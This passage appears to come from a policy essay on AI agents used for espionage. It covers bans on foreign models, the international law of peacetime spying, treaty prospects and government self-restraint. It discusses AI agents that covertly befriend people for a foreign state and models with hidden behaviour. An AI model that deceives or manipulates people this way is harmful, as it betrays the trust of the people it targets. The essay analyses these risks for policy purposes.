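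The case for a ban also depends on whether it covers an app or a model. A downloaded model sends its developer nothing by itself, so banning it protects only against hidden behaviour. Such a ban may be justified for software that runs weapons or writes code for them, but it is harder to justify for a university laboratory studying how the model works.

Nationality is a rough guide in both cases. A hostile intelligence service could put a free report-writing tool on an American platform, using an American model and a company registered in Ireland, and a ban on Chinese products would not block it. Rules about who holds the data and what a tool can connect to would cover more of the risk, but an employer would have to apply them to every product.

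### What international law permits

No treaty bans peacetime espionage in general. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by an international group of legal experts, concludes that spying through computers in peacetime does not in itself violate international law, though the methods a state uses might. Some lawyers think states are free to spy because no rule forbids it. Others think long practice has not made spying lawful, because governments usually deny it and punish the spies they catch.

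States have been reluctant to let courts rule on spying. In 2013 Australian officers seized documents from a lawyer for Timor-Leste, which had accused Australia of bugging Timorese government offices during talks over oil and gas. The International Court of Justice ordered Australia in 2014 not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Australia later returned the documents, Timor-Leste dropped the case, and the court never ruled on the spying itself.

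Existing rules are poorly suited to AI agents that befriend people for a foreign state. A government can expel a diplomat it suspects of spying, and needn't give a reason, but it can't expel an agent running on a foreign server. An intelligence officer who secretly enters another country to recruit someone may violate its sovereignty, but states disagree about how far that principle applies to remote operations. International law also forbids one state to coerce another in matters that are its own to decide, but an agent that asks someone about their week isn't coercing anyone.

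Human rights law protects privacy, but governments disagree about whether they owe that protection to foreigners abroad. Ruth's own government would not have to prove that the friendship broke international law before protesting, imposing sanctions or publishing what it knows.

A new agreement would be hard to reach because democracies want these tools too. SCSP urges American agencies to build AI case officers, with a human approving the decision to recruit. A government that hopes to use AI to befriend foreign officials is unlikely to sign a ban on it, and its rivals would doubt its word if it did. A ban would also be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because inspectors couldn't search every computer that might be running a language model.

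States can also make narrower promises. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets through hacking to help their own companies, but the agreement didn't cover other espionage. Some security researchers saw fewer Chinese break-ins around that time, although the decline had started before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating it. A similar deal might protect engineers at purely commercial companies, but not those who work on military equipment such as submarine pumps.

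Governments can also restrict their own covert operations. The CIA used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover during the hunt for Osama bin Laden, which made some parents there more suspicious of real vaccinators. In 2014 the White House said that the agency would no longer use such programmes. A government could similarly promise that its AI agents would never pose as doctors or crisis counsellors. Outsiders would struggle to check whether it kept the promise, but intelligence officers could refuse an order that broke it.
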